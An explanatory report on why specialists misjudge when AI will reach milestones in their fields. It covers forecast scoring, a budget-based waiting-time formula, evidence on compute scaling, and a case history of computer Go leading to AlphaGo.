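# Why specialists misjudge when AI will reach milestones in their field, and when to discount their forecasts

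## The question, and what counts as a mistimed forecast

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a milestone often come from specialists in the field, such as Go programmers for the board game Go, structural biologists for protein shapes, and mathematicians for proofs. Some of these specialists have predicted dates that were far too late. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a machine would need "maybe ten years" to beat a professional player without a head start, in an interview reprinted in the blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014). In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one, as Science News reported in *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go*.

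Episodes like this raise the question of whether specialists systematically give too little weight to what a much larger budget can do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, claims that AI has surprised experts for over a decade and that researchers persistently underestimate how soon breakthroughs will come. Older forecasts tended to err the other way. Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the original sources of past AI predictions for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expecting in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years. Some recent forecasts have also been too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario of very fast AI progress with events and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the pace they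 had forecast, or about 75% once they had data up to July 2026. A few forecasts that put a milestone too late therefore prove little. To show a bias worth correcting for, the errors would have to lean the same way over many forecasts, and lean further when a well-funded newcomer takes up the problem.

### Terms

An insider is a person whose career is in the field the result would belong to. An AI researcher is an insider only on AI itself. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers when a machine would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Those researchers were outsiders to mathematics, so their answers are no evidence about mathematicians' judgement. An entrant is an organisation that takes up a problem from outside the field's usual groups, most often an AI company with a much larger budget, as DeepMind was in Go. An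 incumbent is a firm or research community already established in the field.

A milestone is a stated result with a test for whether anyone has reached it, and the wording of the test can change the answer. AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match in October 2015, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, so AI reached "beats a professional" five months before "beats a top professional". In mathematics the wording matters more. The milestone in the survey by Grace and colleagues was an AI that solves a long-standing problem "without more input from humans". In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts about AI that solves, or substantially helps to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026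 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof plainly passes the panel's test, but whether it passes the survey's depends on how much of the work was Alpöge's.

Compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, costs money, so budgets matter a lot in AI. A resource assumption is the budget that a forecaster takes for granted when giving a date, and forecasters seldom state it. One reader noticed this assumption in a 2014 comment on the blog post with Coulom's interview. The reader thought ten more years ought to be enough, but said the date was hard to predict because so little money went into Go research. Even when a specialist does state the assumption, most people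 who repeat the date leave it out.

### Medians, probabilities and single surprises

Surveys often summarize forecasters' differing answers with a median forecast, the date with half the answers before it and half after. Suppose five biologists name 2030, 2033, 2040, 2050 and 2090 for the same milestone. The median is 2040, and it would still be 2040 if the last biologist had answered 2500. The average is about 2049 because the one very late answer raises it. The median alone doesn't show that two of the five expected the milestone by 2033.

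One person can also give different probabilities for different dates. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked for the year by which a milestone would have each chance of being feasible. They gave the other half fixed distances, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the chance at each. Then they fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Newspapers quote the year at which the averaged curve reaches 50%, but that year depends on how the question is asked. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents given probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, and those given years put it 34 years away.

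Coulom's "maybe ten years" gives no probability, and he added that he did not like to make predictions. Words such as "maybe" are hard to score. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a survey of 1,700 people in which most readings of "a real possibility" fell between about 20% and 80%. To score Coulom's guess, we have to assume what he meant. Suppose he meant a 50% chance of a win by 2024, with a win equally likely in each year if it had not already happened. The chance of no win in the first two years is then 2 to the power of −0.2, or 87%, which leaves a 13% chance of a win by 2016. On that reading, the win by 2016 was about a one-in-eight event, which is not unusual.

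A single miss doesn't show that a forecaster is bad. Events to which a good forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and someone who saw only one of those cases would misjudge her. David Levy, a chess master and veteran of game-playing AI, was badly wrong in expecting a Go program of world-champion strength only around 2035. But he had won a £500 bet, made in 1968, that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and had correctly forecast that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. He tells the story in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*.

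A forecaster is easier to judge on many such events. If she gives each of twenty unrelated events a 10% chance, about two should happen. If eight do, either she has had a run of luck with a chance of about 4 in 10,000, or her "10%" really means something nearer 40%. A common measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. She scores 0.09 if two of the twenty events happen. If eight happen she scores 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% every time.

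A similar real case began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and panels, collected predictions from specialists and from superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Four of the questions that have since come due concerned AI. Three were about scores on standard tests, and one was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the domain experts 24.6%. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives about 3 in 100,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, but those figures overstate the evidence. Progress in language models lay behind all four results, so one misjudgement was enough to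 spoil every answer, and the evidence is worth perhaps one or two independent surprises. That is still much more than Coulom's guess can provide. The institute also compared its forecasters with trend extrapolation, which assumes that the past rate of progress will continue. Across all 38 questions that had come due, on AI and other subjects, individual forecasters failed to beat it.

A forecast with a deadline can score well even when the forecaster expected the milestone too late. The median expert on the panel of Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. This happened in 2026, so the forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, though the question didn't cover how likely 2026 was.

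### Three ways to get a date wrong

A forecaster who predicts a date must judge how hard the problem is, how much progress money can buy, and whether anyone will spend it. The forecaster can get any of these wrong.

The mathematician I.J. Good made a mistake of difficulty, which is easy to identify because, unlike most forecasters, he stated a budget. Muehlhauser quotes his 1962 guess that a machine able to design better machines would arrive in 1978 at a cost of 10 to the power of 8.7 dollars (about $500 million), give or take a factor of ten. Nobody spent that much on such a machine in the 1970s, but it is very hard to believe that $500 million worth of 1970s computers would have been enough, so the lack of spending does not explain why the forecast failed.

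A subtler mistake is to misjudge how much progress money can buy. A specialist may know every obstacle in a problem and believe that each needs a new idea, and new ideas arrive unpredictably. If more computers and engineers then get around the obstacles, the specialist was right about the obstacles but wrong about how much spending would help. The opposite mistake is just as possible, as when a company wrongly assumes that spending will solve a problem.

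The third judgement lies largely outside the specialist's expertise. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012. Better chips explained part of the rise, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. A Go programmer in 2014 had no particular reason to know what Google would pay for, and if his date was wrong only for this reason, the error is not evidence that he misunderstood Go.

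Asking forecasters what date they would give if their field's budget grew a hundredfold tomorrow separates the last two mistakes. A forecaster who would cut the estimate from ten years to two has only failed to foresee the spending. One who would still say ten years, and then loses to a well-funded entrant in two, has misjudged either what money buys or how hard the milestone is.

Surveys differ in whether respondents must predict a lab's willingness to pursue a milestone. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible once a lab with the largest budgets in the field would need under a year to build a system for it, and told respondents to ignore whether any lab would want to. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) instead asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", so respondents also had to guess whether a lab would spend the money. The researchers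 who answered Grace and colleagues in 2023 put a solution to a long-standing mathematical problem 27 years away. In a later survey, from December 2024, the median was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, who compares that forecast with OpenAI's solution of another Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Doubts about whether a lab would try cannot excuse the 2023 forecast, since respondents were told to ignore that, but they did have to guess how rich the best-resourced lab would become.

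### Capability and deployment

A system reaches a capability milestone when it does a task under test conditions. It reaches a deployment milestone when it is widely used in practice, which also requires approval, trust and investment. A specialist who says "twenty years" may mean the time until hospitals use a system, while the company that seems to prove the specialist wrong means the time until the system passes a test. Scoring a deployment forecast against a capability result makes the forecast look too late when it may have been right.

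Confusion between feasibility and adoption is hard to prevent, even in careful surveys. Grace and colleagues asked about machines that outdo people at every task and about the automation of every occupation, and both times told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The two milestones should arrive at about the same time, but the respondents' 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One explanation they suggest is that people read the second question as about adoption anyway.

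Forecasts of technical results and forecasts of real-world use also go wrong in different directions. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI test results greatly overestimated the spread of climate technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Todd finds that almost everyone underestimated what AI would be able to do, but that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the technical forecasts in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older scenario of AI progress, held up, while its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Forecasts of real-world use are not always too high, however. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how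 AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecasts submitted for 2025 were about right on tests of ability, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care. A correction that improves an insider's forecast of a laboratory result may well make a forecast about hospitals or power stations worse.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory and measurements of how results improve with larger budgets can show how far money should move a date, but not whether forecasters overlook this. A case history sometimes can, if it records what a specialist assumed and who later entered the field with how much money, but it is only as reliable as its quotations. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that the article was full of errors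 and that Minsky denied having said it. Forecasts recorded in advance and later scored avoid this problem and are the best evidence on how often insiders miss and in which direction, but few have come due. Unscored surveys show only what people believe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, leaves open whether experts who now give earlier dates for human-level AI have learned from events or are continuing an old habit of placing it 15 to 25 years ahead. Statistical studies of firms can count failed entrants as well as successful ones across whole industries, but they usually don't include forecasts.

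People retell the cases in which a newcomer embarrassed the experts and mostly forget those in which the experts were right or no newcomer came. Because of this selection effect, the retold stories can all be true and still give a false idea of how often specialists are wrong.

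## Theory and measurement: how a larger budget moves the date

Specialists often forecast by comparing how far their field still has to go with how fast it has been moving. An entrant with far more money starts closer to the goal, and a short calculation gives the number of years this saves.

### The waiting-time formula

Suppose a milestone needs K times the effective resources that the field has today. Effective resources are the compute a group can use multiplied by how efficiently its methods use it, so halving the calculation a program needs counts the same as doubling the speed of the computer. If these resources double every d years, the field has to wait for log₂(K) doublings, and the formula is:

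wait = d × log₂(K)

If K = 1,000 and d = 1 year, the milestone is about 10 years away, because ten doublings multiply resources by 1,024.

An entrant with R times the field's budget has only a factor of K/R left to cover, so its wait is d × log₂(K/R). No budget can bring the wait below the engineering time, the months or years a team needs to build and test a system. An entrant with R = 200 has a factor of 5 left, which takes about 2.3 years. A specialist who knew K and d exactly but did not consider the entrant would give a date more than seven years too late.

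The entrant saves d × log₂(R) years, about 7.6 in this example. This saving doesn't depend on K, so a larger budget brings a hard milestone forward by as many years as an easy one, so long as K is well above R. The saving also grows slowly with the budget. Doubling R to 400 saves one more year, and misjudging R by a factor of ten shifts the forecast date by 3.3 years, so a rough estimate of the budget is enough. The pace of the field matters more. If resources double only every two years, the specialists expect to wait 20 years and the entrant needs 4.6, so the same budget makes the specialists' error twice as large.

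In the example, the field reaches the milestone on its own in year 10, but an entrant with 200 times the budget could reach it at any time after year 2.3. If such an entrant starts in year 5 and needs a year of engineering, it finishes in year 6.

The calculation so far assumes that money can buy all of the needed improvement, which is rarely true. If it can buy only a factor of 10 out of the 1,000, and the remaining factor of 100 has to come from new ideas that arrive at the old pace, then about 6.6 years remain. An entrant with 200 times the budget then does no better than one with 10 times, and the specialist who said ten years is wrong by only 3.3 years. To allow for this, the formula should use either R or the buyable factor, whichever is smaller. A specialist who says that a problem needs new ideas is claiming that the buyable factor is small. But a company that hires twenty researchers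 to work on a problem that previously occupied three should get new ideas faster than the old pace.

### What more compute bought in five fields

The formula assumes that each doubling of resources brings a field the same distance closer to its goal. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tested a similar assumption in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they collected records of systems' performance and compute use, and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute. The weather records come from the US weather agency NOAA, the protein records from CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins, and the oil records from BP's exploratory offshore wells.

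| Field and measure | Data points | Change with ten times the compute | Variation explained | Variation explained, changes only | Growth of compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Elo rating | 31 | +242 | 88% | 3% | 38% |
| Go, Elo rating | 104 | +246 | 49% | 24% | 95% |
| Temperature three days ahead, error in °F | 22 | −0.33 | 94% | 37% | 51% |
| Protein folding, score from 0 to 100 | 5 | +6.7 | 87% | 95% | 145% |
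| Oil wells, success rate | 33 | +43 percentage points | 85% | 18% | 70% |

Elo is a rating scale on which a chess player rated about 240 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80%. In all five fields, each tenfold increase in compute added a roughly constant amount to the result, as the formula requires. Steady growth in compute then gives steady improvement, and a sudden large increase gives a jump. The Go figures match the worked example. The compute that Go programs used nearly doubled every year, so d is about 1, and a K of 1,000 corresponds to a program about 740 Elo points short of its goal.

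According to Thompson and colleagues, weather forecasters commonly aim for a model that divides the atmosphere into cells 1 kilometre wide, with more vertical levels and more variables, which would take about 2,000 times the compute (K = 2,000). If compute keeps growing at about 50% a year, that model is 19 years away. A budget 200 times larger would cut the wait to under six years. But a finer grid is only a means to better forecasts, and AI weather models have since produced good forecasts without one.

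Thompson and colleagues conclude that compute explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these fields. This is too strong, because their percentages measure how closely the data points lie along the fitted line. Algorithms improved over the same decades as compute and performance rose, so a line fitted to compute alone attributes the effects of better algorithms to compute. In 2008, the creators of the Go program MoGo moved it to supercomputers and at the same time adopted Monte Carlo tree search, a new way to evaluate a move by playing out many games from it. Such a fit can't separate the effects of the two changes. In chess, Thompson and colleagues cite a test in which a modern program on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue needed vastly more compute to beat him a few years later.

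The problem is clearest in the oil figures. BP's compute grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 percentage points for each factor of ten would have raised its success rate by more than 200 points. Thompson and colleagues offset this impossible gain by estimating that the success rate for a fixed amount of compute fell by 14 points a year, but it could not have fallen that fast for two decades either. Both estimates are large because compute rose steadily over time, which makes the two effects hard to separate in the data. The estimates also come from BP alone. Thompson and colleagues meant to study four companies, but they had too little data for two of the others and did not trust Chevron's.

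A common remedy is to ignore the levels and test whether larger increases in compute between data points went with larger improvements. Thompson and colleagues did this in a supplement, with results shown in the table's "changes only" column. In chess, the gain from ten times the compute falls from 242 Elo points to 93, and compute explains almost none of the variation. For temperatures four to seven days ahead, they found no significant link. The gain in Go falls much less, from 246 points to 209. The protein result is based on four changes and deserves little weight. They point out that the test is harsh because programmers may need years to make full use of new hardware.

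Thompson and colleagues' main defence is that engineers in these fields have tested the effect of compute directly. NOAA, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether twice the compute would improve a forecast. Deep Blue's designers had estimated a gain of 200 Elo points for each tenfold increase in speed, close to the 242 in the table. Thompson and colleagues also argue that owners would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that did not help. The spending is good evidence that compute helps, but weaker evidence of how much, since the owners might have paid the same for half the benefit.

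A second protein analysis in the supplement matters more for specialists' forecasts. Rosetta@home, a project of David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, spreads its calculations over tens of thousands of computers, and its researchers measured how much the same method improved with more compute. On the hardest proteins, ten times the compute added 0.3 points out of 100, according to the supplement's table. (The text beside the table gives a gain of 3%, which doesn't match.) Across the five systems in the main analysis, two of which were DeepMind's AlphaFold programs, the gain was 6.7 points. A structural biologist who had seen the Rosetta measurements would have had good reason to think that spending more on compute would help very little. The larger gains went to teams whose new methods could use the extra compute. Measurements of an existing method can therefore mislead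 the people who know it best, because the buyable factor for that method may not apply to the method an entrant will build.

### Jumps in thinly funded fields

If money moves dates in this way, sudden advances should be most common on problems that had received little funding. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in September 2021 in a long written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects advanced AI to arrive abruptly. Christiano argued that AlphaGo jumped ahead because a large laboratory built it, whereas the previous leading program was the work of one programmer. In a crowded field, competitors have already made the easy improvements, so nobody can leap far ahead. Companies were already investing heavily in AI in general, so he expected its progress to be fairly smooth.

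Christiano also tried to measure the jump in Go. Programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year since 1980. He estimated that the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, which was close to the trend. DeepMind's later versions gained about eight more stones. He first put them about six years ahead of the trend, then revised that to about ten a few hours later. At one doubling a year, ten years corresponds to some 1,000 times the effective resources. He attributed only about three stones of the lead to compute, so by his estimate most of what DeepMind's money bought was engineering and better methods. Yudkowsky suspected that measuring in stones rather than Elo points made the jump look smaller in hindsight. Christiano answered that his trend came from a graph made in 2014.

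Yudkowsky's main reply was that money spent on a field rarely goes to exactly the right project. The Wright brothers' aeroplane took a tiny part of the world's spending on transport, and the first nuclear reactor a small part of its spending on military research. When AlphaGo appeared, other companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of similar size was building a Go program with a large company's computers. He also argued that a design can share nearly all its parts with its predecessors and still do something they could not do at all. A pile of uranium just large enough to sustain a chain reaction, for example, can produce far more power than one slightly smaller.

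Whether a field counts as thinly funded thus depends on where one draws its boundary. Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that AlphaGo came from a strong team on a problem that few others were working on. They disagree about whether the same can happen inside an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars. Spending on the particular problem is the useful figure for judging a specialist's forecast, because a discipline with a large budget can have only a handful of people working on the problem the milestone concerns.

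For its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a project on the history of technology meant to inform forecasts about AI, AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends. It measured a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once, and counted only jumps of at least ten years. Twenty of the 38 trends had one, and 15 had a jump of 100 years or more. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counted ten events that clearly contributed more to some measure than another century at the old rate would have. But AI Impacts (2015) had deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these counts are at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are.

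They also exclude most of the gains that a larger budget can produce. The entrant in the worked example gains 7.6 years, which is below the threshold of ten, so a specialist can misjudge a date by almost eight years without any event that the project would have counted. In a field whose resources double every year, an entrant would need about 1,000 times the usual budget to gain ten years. Gaining 100 years would take a factor of 10 to the power of 30, which no one could pay. Money alone could produce a jump of a century only in a very slow field, such as one whose resources double every ten years, where it would take a budget 1,000 times larger. The large jumps that AI Impacts found must mostly come from something other than money, or from fields that had hardly been progressing.

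### How far insiders' budgets lag behind

Few specialists have had the chance to see what 200 times their budget would do. When Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from the protein-folding contest, only five gave enough information to work out how much compute the teams had used. A community that hardly records its compute will struggle to base forecasts on it. In Go, MoGo's use of supercomputers in 2008 was the exception. No Go program ran on more expensive hardware until AlphaGo, eight years later, so for most of that time even the best Go programmers had no recent experience of a large budget. They did have long experience of slow progress, since programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best players (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*).

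AI companies' budgets have meanwhile grown enormously. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. That rate is about $40 billion a year. A university group with $1 million a year for computing, which many would consider generous, has 1/40,000 of that. Anthropic would not devote everything to one problem, but 1% of its spending would still be 400 times the group's budget. A field that doubles its resources every year would take more than eight years to increase them that much.

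The gap can also widen over time. The compute that Go programs used doubled each year, while the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew tenfold a year, by OpenAI's measure. The two rates are not quite comparable, because OpenAI counted the calculation used in training and Thompson and colleagues measured the speed of the machine a program ran on. If we compare them anyway, the AI industry's lead grew fivefold each year, so each year before an entrant arrived added 2.3 years to the time it could save. A Go specialist who extrapolated the field's own trend would have missed this growing lead.

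### How fast a given result gets cheaper

The lead from a large budget doesn't last long, because the cost of matching a result falls quickly once someone has achieved it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated how the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games changed over time. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could answer 75% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

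The rate depends on the subject and on how old the result is. The cost fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems and 7- to 10-fold on games. For a newly achieved score, it falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Earlier estimates varied even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one that ranges from 10- to 1,000-fold a year depending on the level of performance, and another that gives about 24-fold for one set of mathematics problems and 3-fold for another.

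If prices fall 13-fold a year, a group with one two-hundredth of a company's budget could match the company's result about two years after it appeared. This helps forecast when an ability will spread, but not when it will first appear, because the price series contains only scores that some system has already reached. The series also omits some of the cost of using AI. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work requires repeated attempts, checks and a person's approval, and expected the cost of a finished task to fall much more slowly. Another noted that AI companies run at a loss, so part of the fall in price may come from a subsidy.

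### Where money helps

A large budget has the most effect when it can buy a big part of K and the engineering time is short. Both conditions depend more on the problem than on the entrant. A clear measure of success helps. With Elo ratings, temperature errors or the protein score, a team can quickly tell whether a change has improved a system, so a company can try thousands of versions and keep the best. Without such a measure, extra engineers produce more changes but cannot tell which ones worked.

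The system also needs examples to learn from. A Go program can create its own practice games, and more chips let it create more of them. Grace records that in October 2017 DeepMind had a version trained only by playing against itself, which won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player in May. Where a system cannot practise like this, it depends on the examples people have already collected. If there are few, more compute will not produce new ones, and the buyable factor stays small until someone pays for the slower work of collecting more.

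Checking an answer has to be cheap and quick as well. A computer can score a finished Go game at once, and a three-day weather forecast can be checked after three days. Testing a prediction about an offshore oil field means drilling a well, which costs about $650 million on average, according to an estimate that Thompson and colleagues quote. Slow checks add directly to the engineering time. If a milestone needs three rounds of trials that take a year each, the entrant in the worked example cannot finish in 2.3 years, and doubling its budget again would not help. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts the same divide across science, with physical research likely to have advanced less by 2030 than work that researchers can do on a computer.

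Deployment milestones depend even less on compute. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that approval and procedure took up the rest of the time. A budget large enough to cut the design time to an hour would barely change the date when patients receive the vaccine.

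## Case history: computer Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. By 1997 computers had beaten the best human players at draughts and chess, but their method does not work in Go. A chess program works through the possible moves, the replies and the replies to those, then scores the positions it reaches, largely by counting pieces. A Go player has about 250 possible moves each turn, against about 35 in chess, and no simple count shows who is ahead.

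### Forecasts before AlphaGo

AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015 and beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. People had forecast the following dates for a program that could match professionals or champions.

| When | Who | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go fan | a hundred years, maybe longer | 2097 or later |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of Deep Blue | within 10 years | by 2017 |
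| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 4 years | 2015 |
| June 2012 | Audience at a computer science conference | nearly all, ten years or more | 2022 or later |
| March 2014 | Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | "maybe ten years" | about 2024 |
| 2014 | Jonathan Schaeffer, games researcher | plausibly "soon" | none |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling, games researcher | at most 5 years | by 2020 |

Hut and most of the 2012 audience were outsiders to computer Go. In The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), Hut said, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go." Smithsonian Magazine later repeated the line. He reasoned that a bright beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of study. This fairly described the programs of 1997, but it was little evidence of how fast they would improve.

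The 2012 forecast was a show of hands at a celebration of Alan Turing's hundredth birthday. About 33 winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, were due to attend, but the whole audience could vote and nobody recorded how the prizewinners voted. Before the vote, Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, recalled how badly other people had overestimated chess programs around 1980. His own guess for chess had been 2011, which was 14 years too late. The moderator then counted down from 90 years in steps of ten, without making clear whether a hand raised at 50 meant "about 50 years" or "within 50 years". Only one man raised his hand for less than ten years, without giving a technical reason, and the others laughed.

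Hsu is the only forecaster in the table known to have stated a resource assumption. He thought that searching a trillion positions per second would be enough, according to insideHPC's *Honestly, is nothing sacred?* (2007), and that cheap reprogrammable chips would put such a machine within reach of university students. He planned to use the same kind of search as Deep Blue and expected Monte Carlo methods, which rely on random sampling, to play no significant role. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* replied that Monte Carlo was "obviously" the most promising direction. Hsu's date was right, but the October 2015 version of AlphaGo used Monte Carlo search and examined about 60,000 positions per second, some 17 million times fewer than he had assumed.

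Schaeffer had worked on game-playing programs for decades at the University of Alberta, whose researchers wrote the Go program Fuego. In IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, he and two colleagues predicted that programs would "eventually" match human grandmasters. Schaeffer added that ten years earlier he had not expected this to happen in his lifetime.

Bowling's forecast comes from Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote an analysis of AlphaGo in early 2016. At a conference in 2015, Brundage asked Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Brundage also reported that Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for games, recalled a meeting about a year earlier where researchers generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. These researchers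 had considered the effect of a change in budget, which Coulom's interviewer did not ask him about. Both reports date from after AlphaGo's first win, when people had more reason to remember the forecasts that came true, but Brundage said he and others had already criticised Coulom's pessimism on Twitter.

### Monte Carlo search and the strength of programs

In 2006 Coulom found a way around the problem of scoring positions and called it Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends and records only who won. It repeats this many thousands of times and uses the share of wins as the score.

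The program keeps a tree of the moves it has considered and repeats four steps. It follows the tree down to a promising position, plays a random game from there, updates the win counts of every move on the path, and adds a new position to the tree. It plays more games from moves with high win rates, but also tries neglected moves in case they are better than they look. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most wins. As Schaeffer and his colleagues note, 65,000 wins in 100,000 tries are safer evidence than 7 in 10, even though the percentage is lower.

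Pascutto, in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, describes progress before 2006 as a "snail's pace" that had left the best programs about as strong as an average amateur. The improvement after 2006 shows most clearly in games with handicaps, in which the weaker side starts with extra stones on the board. One stone corresponds to roughly one amateur rank. The website computer-go.info lists games between professionals and programs, including these:

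| Date | Program | Professional (rank) | Program's head start | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | MoGoTW | Catalin Taranu (5 dan) | 7 stones | program |
| November 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba (4 dan) | 6 stones | program |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi (6 dan) | 5 stones | program |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya (9 dan) | 4 stones | program |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda (9 dan) | 4 stones | program |
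| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Chikun Cho (9 dan) | 3 stones | professional |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui (2 dan) | none | program, 5–0 |
| March 2016 | Zen | Koichi Kobayashi (9 dan) | 3 stones | program |

The programs gained three stones in less than two years, then stalled at a handicap of about four stones for three years or more. Most rows are single games, and the organisers chose the handicaps, so each row could be off by a stone or so. A $1,000 bet shows the same rapid progress before the stall. John Tromp, a strong amateur, settled it by beating the program Many Faces of Go 4–0 in December 2010, but he lost a rerun 1–3 to Zen in January 2012.

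### What trend extrapolation gave

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected several records of the strength of Go programs and found that most showed gains of about one stone a year. In one series of prize matches, however, the handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, and in another stretch it stayed the same for three years.

At a gain of one stone a year, Zen's win with a four-stone handicap in March 2012 pointed to an even match with a top professional in about 2016. Its rating on an online Go server that June was 5 dan, fewer than five stones below the best players, which gives about 2017. Yamashita's own extrapolation in 2011 gave 2015. All three dates are within about a year of the Lee Sedol match. People who followed the programs closely also expected steady progress. In *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), a thread on a Go forum, 22 of 27 voters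 expected a program to reach the next rank within two years.

When Coulom was interviewed in March 2014, programs still needed a four-stone handicap, so the same method, using the old rate of progress, gave a later date of 2018. Anyone who gave more weight to the previous two years might not have named a date at all. Coulom's guess of 2024 allowed for slower progress than the long-run trend. Schaeffer and his colleagues also noticed the slowdown but remained optimistic.

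The Go programmers also had a reason to think money would not help much. Several told Coulom's interviewer that a program's strength depended almost entirely on the quality of its code. Their annual tournament allowed any hardware, and some teams used supercomputers with 2,048 cores, but Crazy Stone and Zen led the field on 64. MoGoTW needed a seven-stone head start to win in July 2010 on 512 supercomputer cores, while Zen won with five stones a year later on 26 cores. Tests that Grace collected showed that doubling a program's compute added about 100 Elo points, and less with each further doubling. But like the Rosetta measurements in protein folding, all of these observations concerned an existing method, in this case random playouts.

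### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical settings. The policy network gave each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 of their games. DeepMind then had the network play against versions of itself, adjusting its settings to win more often, until it beat the original network in 80% of games. Without search, it played at about the level of a 3-dan amateur.

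DeepMind trained the value network to estimate the chance of winning from a position, using 30 million games that the policy network had played against itself. Schaeffer and his colleagues had concluded in 2014 that it was best to skip this kind of evaluation, because nobody could write down what makes a Go position good. The value network learned to evaluate positions from examples, so nobody had to write down the criteria.

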